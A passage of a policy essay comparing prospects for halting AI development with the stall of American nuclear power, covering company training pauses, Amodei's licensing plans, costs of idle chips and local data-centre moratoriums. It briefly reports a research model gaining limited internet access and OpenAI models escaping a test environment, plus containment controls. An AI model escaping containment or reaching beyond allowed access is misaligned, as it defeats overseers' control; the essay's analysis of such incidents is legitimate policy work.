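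Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the news site Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little, but could ruin a start-up that wanted to train a large model. Sacks had already argued in September that companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

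Critics who want more regulation are suspicious of Amodei too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that competition for customers and investors makes the risks worse. But he points out that when Anthropic called for everyone to slow down, it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf's remedy is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. Because companies have these interests, he does not think they should set the pace.

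Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Parts of the November plan partly answer them. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits, and he argues against both. A power to block training would also fall first on the companies training the most capable models, including Anthropic, which had been subject to such a power in June. Anthropic might still have a self-interested reason to prefer a law with stated criteria, since the alternative could be another unexplained letter.

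The accusation of regulatory capture is more persuasive about the cost of compliance than about the wait. The wait would mainly hold back the leaders and let others catch up, because a start-up well behind the frontier would have no "much stronger" model to delay. Whether the audits shut out competitors depends on where the law sets its thresholds, and the plan is still an outline.

Sacks is right that companies can slow down by themselves, but he leaves out why they find it hard. If two companies both prefer a slow race to a fast one, each may still go fast because it expects the other to. Permission to slow down doesn't solve this problem, but a law that binds both companies does. The companies' own pauses show roughly how much they will slow down without such a law.

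### How long the pauses lasted

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. The company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

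Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is longer and did not follow an incident. The table lists these pauses alongside those that governments have imposed on models.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | About four weeks, 2023 | New privacy controls and an age check |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 18 days, June 2026 | A review by the Commerce Department |
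| Some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks, from August 2026 | A set length |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days, September 2026 | Stronger containment |
| Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Better security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | No end date, since November 2026 | Better filters against misuse |

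Every completed pause lasted less than a month and a half. The AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. By this estimate, each week of delay postpones those capabilities by 8 to 12 hours. The effect is small partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so much of the progress that would have gone into the next model is still being made while the main training run is on hold. Other companies are also free to continue.

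The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it measures only one of the delay's possible benefits. Anthropic says it wants the time to improve security and alignment. Six weeks could be enough to close a particular security hole before a more capable model exists to exploit it, even though the delay postpones advanced AI by a negligible amount.

Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu writes that the company was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Companies that expected a long halt would have trouble raising this much money, and investors do not seem to expect one.

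### A ratchet or a passing reaction?

Restrictions on particular models have proved reversible. Italy and the United States each lifted theirs within a month, allowing the service back online before the original complaint was fully resolved. In June, officials who had wanted a pretext for a long halt had one, but they gave it up.

The European delay is also evidence against a ratchet, because legislators loosened the rules for high-risk uses before they had taken effect. However, the rules are only postponed and remain law. California passed a weaker bill, SB 53, than the one it first considered, and regulation often begins this way. SB 53 could become the basis for stricter rules, since a state that already collects reports of safety incidents will find it easier to argue for new requirements after a bad one. The 99–1 vote in the Senate is evidence that such state laws are hard to remove.

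Companies' pauses grew more ambitious over the autumn, but a company can end its own pause whenever it likes. The pauses would form part of a ratchet only if a law made them compulsory. The September accord could make such a law less likely, because it lets politicians say that the companies are dealing with the problem.

Data centre rules look most like the start of a ratchet. They have spread from local governments to a whole state within about a year, most new bills no longer try to attract developers, and New York's pause led to demands for stricter rules. Local officials also lose little by refusing a site, since their voters get the benefits of better AI wherever the data centre is built. The veto-point argument predicts this pattern for the United States.

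These measures are very recent, and no state has yet had to decide whether to end a moratorium. Rules can look permanent in their first year because nobody has had a reason to repeal them. Data centres bring tax revenue, and a state that loses them to its neighbours might change its mind, as several countries did about nuclear power when they ran short of electricity. The best early evidence will come from New York, when its pause comes up for renewal, and from Virginia, where a moratorium would affect an industry that already employs people and funds local services.

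## Which causes of the nuclear stall could act on AI

Six conditions helped rules to halt reactors. Utilities needed a licence before they could build, the safety standard never defined a reactor as safe enough, and regulators could demand changes during construction. Opponents had a right to intervene. Utilities borrowed heavily and repaid the money over decades, so delays were expensive, and they could burn coal or gas if they gave up on a reactor. New York can refuse a permit for a data centre, much as the federal government could refuse one for a reactor, but no American official has to approve a training run.

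The table shows which of these conditions apply to AI in the United States now and which would apply under the plans Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in June and November 2026.

| Condition | AI models now | AI models under Amodei's plans | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence before building | No | Partly; the government could block risky training | Yes |
| A safety standard with no stopping point | No | Possible, depending on the wording | Seldom; developers can design around many of the rules |
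| Changes midway | Only to released models | Possible | Sometimes |
| Rights for opponents to intervene | Only lawsuits after harm | None proposed | Yes |
| Heavy borrowing repaid over decades | Heavy spending, but it has to pay off within years | No change | Partly; the buildings last, but the chips don't |
| Cheap substitutes | Partly; older models and people | No change | Yes; other sites |

### Licences, standards and changes midway

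In June Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. This power resembles the operating licence for a finished reactor, except that a company could still use an unreleased model internally, while a utility cannot use a reactor without a licence. The power to block training, which Amodei added in November, is closer to a construction permit.

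Neither plan is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want an AI law, but the White House may resist one, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

The June plan also does not define an acceptable level of risk. It calls for "high standards of safety" and for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Limiting the tests to four dangers restricts what a regulator may examine, but does not set how small the risk has to be. The ALARA rule had the same gap. It covered only radiation exposure, yet engineers could not tell when they had done enough to reduce it.

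That gap could matter if the regulator is cautious. AI Impacts observes that officials get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and are not held to account for failing to approve something good. It sees no particular reason for AI to be different, although it is unsure whether AI regulators would face the same incentives. So far officials have been more flexible than this suggests. Italy's data protection authority and the US Commerce Department both let a popular model return within a month.

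New rules would also affect fewer AI projects midway. If regulators made one important change every two years, a reactor that takes ten years to build would face about five changes, while a four-month training run would have only a one-in-six chance of facing any. The changes would usually be cheaper too. A company can often add a filter to a finished model or retrain it in days or weeks, whereas reactor builders sometimes had to chip out concrete. But a rule about the data or methods used at the start of training could force the company to begin again.

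Nobody outside an AI company has a right to a hearing before the company trains a model, and Amodei does not propose one. But if an agency had to approve AI models, opponents could probably challenge its approvals in court. The law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 was a general environmental statute, and it delayed reactors because a federal agency had to approve them.

AI has weaker substitutes than nuclear power does. A coal plant produces the same electricity as a reactor, but an older model or a human worker can do only some of what a better model could. American customers could also turn to Chinese models if American companies stopped, which would make a halt less painful for them but alarm their government.

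### What it costs to leave chips idle

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. If it has to wait a year before switching them on, it loses $2 billion, not counting lost revenue. If it borrowed the money at 10%, it also owes $1 billion in interest. A finished reactor that cost $10 billion would incur the same interest, but it would lose hardly any value, because it could sell the same electricity a year later. After a five-year wait, the reactor's owner would owe 61% more but still have a working reactor, while the chips would be worthless.

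The loss could be larger. If chip speed at a given price doubles every two years, existing chips lose about 29% of their value in the first year, or $2.9 billion. The loss could also be smaller, because old chips keep earning money while computing power is scarce.

Lost revenue would probably matter even more. The research firm Bloomberg NEF estimates that AI computing capacity earns about $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month, as Utility Dive reported in August 2026. That is about $21 billion a year, compared with about $0.4 billion for a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. A year's delay therefore costs a one-gigawatt data centre more than fifty times as much revenue as the reactor, although filling the data centre with chips also costs far more than building the reactor.

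These losses apply only to chips that a company already owns and cannot use. A company that expects a delay can postpone its order and later get better chips for the same money. A ban on training might not leave any chips idle, because the company could use them to run the models it already has. Rules that stop a nearly finished data centre from opening would hurt companies most.

Because delays are so expensive, rules could ruin the investment in a data centre with a shorter delay than they imposed on reactors. But the same losses give AI companies a strong reason to lobby against every delay. Utilities had less reason to lobby because they could usually pass the extra cost on to their customers, while an AI company that did so could lose its customers.

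AI companies can also afford to lobby. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The axis of US decline*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will invest a combined $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. These four can pay for much of this from their profits in advertising, shopping and software, so they depend less on lenders than the utilities did. Smaller companies are more vulnerable to losing outside funding. Heatmap, an energy news site, considers the AI boom's finances unstable. If investors lost confidence, construction could stop without any new rules, and people might later argue about the cause, as they still do about the nuclear stall.

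### Who would defend AI

The benefits of a new AI model reach voters much faster than those of a reactor. A utility that ordered a reactor in the early 1970s might have started it up ten years later, and its customers would have noticed no difference in their electricity. People can use a new model the day it is released, and they notice at once if it disappears, as users of Doubao's companions did in China. A model that nobody has used yet would be easier to stop, because few people would miss it. This also helps explain why cancelled reactors had so few defenders.

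According to the blog Live in the Future, nuclear power lost politically because it had no organised supporters beyond the utilities. Far more people might object to a halt on AI. The blog reports that 91% of American small businesses use AI, which seems high, but the Chinese chatbot Doubao alone has hundreds of millions of users. But people can use a technology without supporting it. Almost every American used electricity in the 1970s, and this did not make them defend reactors. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast, and many of them presumably use it.

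AI companies have more at stake than reactor owners did. AI Impacts expects them to keep more of the value that AI creates. Much of a reactor's benefit is cleaner air, which utilities are not paid for.

Military value is another difference between nuclear power and AI. The US Navy kept building reactors for its ships while utilities were cancelling theirs, so the civilian stall did little harm to the armed forces. An AI model that writes a company's software may also be able to find weaknesses in an enemy's software. An article in The National Interest (2025) drew lessons for AI from the Atomic Age, but it started from President Eisenhower's warning in 1953 that the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks of AI as a weapon will expect governments to keep developing it. Governments could still stop private companies and exempt their own laboratories, which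 would resemble what happened with reactors.

An accident might frighten people less if it did not happen in a particular place. Families near Three Mile Island knew they were the ones in danger. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, there was nobody to evacuate. A large AI-assisted cyberattack could affect every voter in the country at once, which might produce a stronger reaction than a local accident. But people could argue for months about whether AI had caused the attack.

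AI Impacts points out another reason nuclear-style rules might not make AI safe. Two reactors produce about twice as much waste as one, so building fewer reactors reduces the danger, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Rules that prevented nine out of ten such systems would be a great success by nuclear standards, but might not prevent a catastrophe.

### Data centres as the new reactors

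Like reactors, data centres have sites, neighbours and permits, so the nuclear precedent fits them much better than it fits AI models. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to local nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked about them in 2001, a period that includes the Fukushima accident.

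When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and electricity. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Fewer mentioned AI itself. Amodei nevertheless sees the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. Developers could win over many opponents by using less water and paying for their own electricity if the reasons people gave Gallup are their real ones, but such concessions will achieve little if Amodei is right.

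Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* gives some evidence for Amodei's view. It reports that communities have rejected plans even when developers offered water-saving cooling and noise limits. But Iceotope sells cooling equipment, and a few rejected plans do not show how often concessions work.

Opposition to data centres is unusually broad. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 opposition groups in 49 states, and quoted experts who were unsure whether the issue would stay outside party politics. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Developers cancelled more than 50 projects in roughly the first seven months of 2026, more than twice the previous year's rate. In Michigan they dropped about 71% of the proposals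 that met opposition, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*.

Most data centre construction is going ahead despite these figures. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes a project-by-project audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers planned about 21 gigawatts of data centres in places with a moratorium, but SemiAnalysis found that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027. Most moratoriums failed to delay the planned project because it was on a different site, already had its permit, or would not need one until later.

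The audit left out Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies in August to stop approving data centres until they had checked the projects' demand for power and water. Bloomberg NEF calculated that this put almost 50 gigawatts at risk of delay, about a fifth of all planned American capacity. More than 70% of the Texas projects it was tracking were at an early stage, so the immediate effect was much smaller. The order had no end date, but by mid-November the state's environmental regulators were reviewing permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). It is unclear whether lobbying played any part in the resumption.

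Local refusals mostly move data centres instead of stopping them, because developers can build wherever a town accepts. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, writes that Americans seem to want their country to win the AI race but another town to host the equipment. Japanese utilities lost close to half of their proposed reactor sites to local opposition and still built 54 reactors. AI developers have even more choice of sites, because a power station has to connect to its customers' grid, while a data centre that trains models can be thousands of miles from its users, or even abroad. A country that refused every site might therefore lose the data centres without stopping the training.

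A real halt to construction would need many states to act at once, which does not look close to happening. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states had at least one local pause by August, but that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York.

Permits may not be the main obstacle. The Next Web cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 will arrive on time, because of shortages of transformers, chips and workers. If a developer has to wait a year for a transformer anyway, a year's wait for a permit may add no delay. Forecasts like this call for some caution. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar claim about 2026 and traces it to news sites that exaggerated a Bloomberg article.

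### How far the analogy holds

AI could stall as nuclear power did without anyone banning it. Live in the Future describes a "nuclear scenario" in which a thousand small rules, each reasonable, make innovation impossible for anyone without a billion-dollar legal department. Reactors stalled this way, and because idle chips are expensive, shorter delays could do the same damage to AI. However, the companies at the frontier have such legal departments or could pay for them, so these rules would stop start-ups first.

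Pethokoukis adds that AI faces some of the same opponents as nuclear power. About 200 environmental groups, including Greenpeace USA, signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres. The Sierra Club did not sign, but it opposes nuclear power and is mostly critical of data centres. Pethokoukis suspects that some activists welcome the fight over data centres as a new way to attack the nuclear revival, but he has no direct evidence of this. Groups that spent decades contesting power stations already know how to use hearings and lawsuits, which makes the nuclear precedent more relevant.

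The main argument against the analogy is that nuclear power was easy to give up because other fuels do the same job (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). China's experience partly supports this. Its government wants reactors and builds them cheaply, but they still supply only a small share of the country's electricity because China has other ways to generate power. Regulation was therefore restricting a technology that had only a modest advantage. If advanced AI can do what no other technology can, the same amount of regulation would meet far more resistance.

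This objection is convincing for AI that already does most human work, since its value would be obvious. It is less convincing for the next model or two, whose advantage over existing models may also be modest. A halt would have to begin with some particular model, so rules could slow AI while each new model still looks dispensable. But most of the conditions that applied to reactors do not yet apply to AI models. They would apply only after a national licensing law was passed, and companies with trillions of dollars invested would fight over its wording.

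### Safety work before the boom

Some people conclude instead that nuclear power suffered from too little safety work early on. CNAS fears that an accident could turn the public against AI, as happened with nuclear power. In March 2025 it warned that closing the government's AI Safety Institute, as officials were reportedly planning to do, would be a "self-inflicted wound" for progress as well as safety.

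Accidents did much to turn the American public against reactors, though orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Early safety work would probably have helped more by preventing design changes during construction than by preventing accidents. By the time the Atomic Energy Commission held its hearings on emergency cooling, many reactors were already waiting for approval. If engineers had settled the cooling question ten years earlier, utilities could have designed their plants accordingly instead of rebuilding half-finished ones.

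Safety research can also slow an industry. Regulators tightened the nuclear rules each time engineers discovered a new way for a reactor to fail. How much a discovery adds to costs depends on when it comes. AI companies have an advantage because they train a new model every few months and can often fix a problem in the next one. The French state utility similarly saved its engineers' improvements for the next series of reactors. Waiting for the next model works only if the current one is safe enough to leave in service.

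Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build up the ability to act later. They think some policies can reduce risk without slowing innovation much. Companies might not be fully reassured, because a government with skilled inspectors and legal powers would also be much better at imposing a halt.

Not everyone accepts that the nuclear rules were excessive. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, defend ALARA and the radiation model behind it against their critics. If the rules were mostly justified, part of what utilities paid was the cost of making reactors safe, and earlier research would have shown them the full cost of a safe reactor sooner. Some utilities might then never have ordered reactors.

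California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers report serious incidents, is the closest American equivalent of early safety work by a regulator. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how the state implements the law to influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If officials use the reports to set a definite standard before the next, more capable generation of models arrives, developers will know what they have to meet when they start training, a certainty the nuclear industry never had during its boom.
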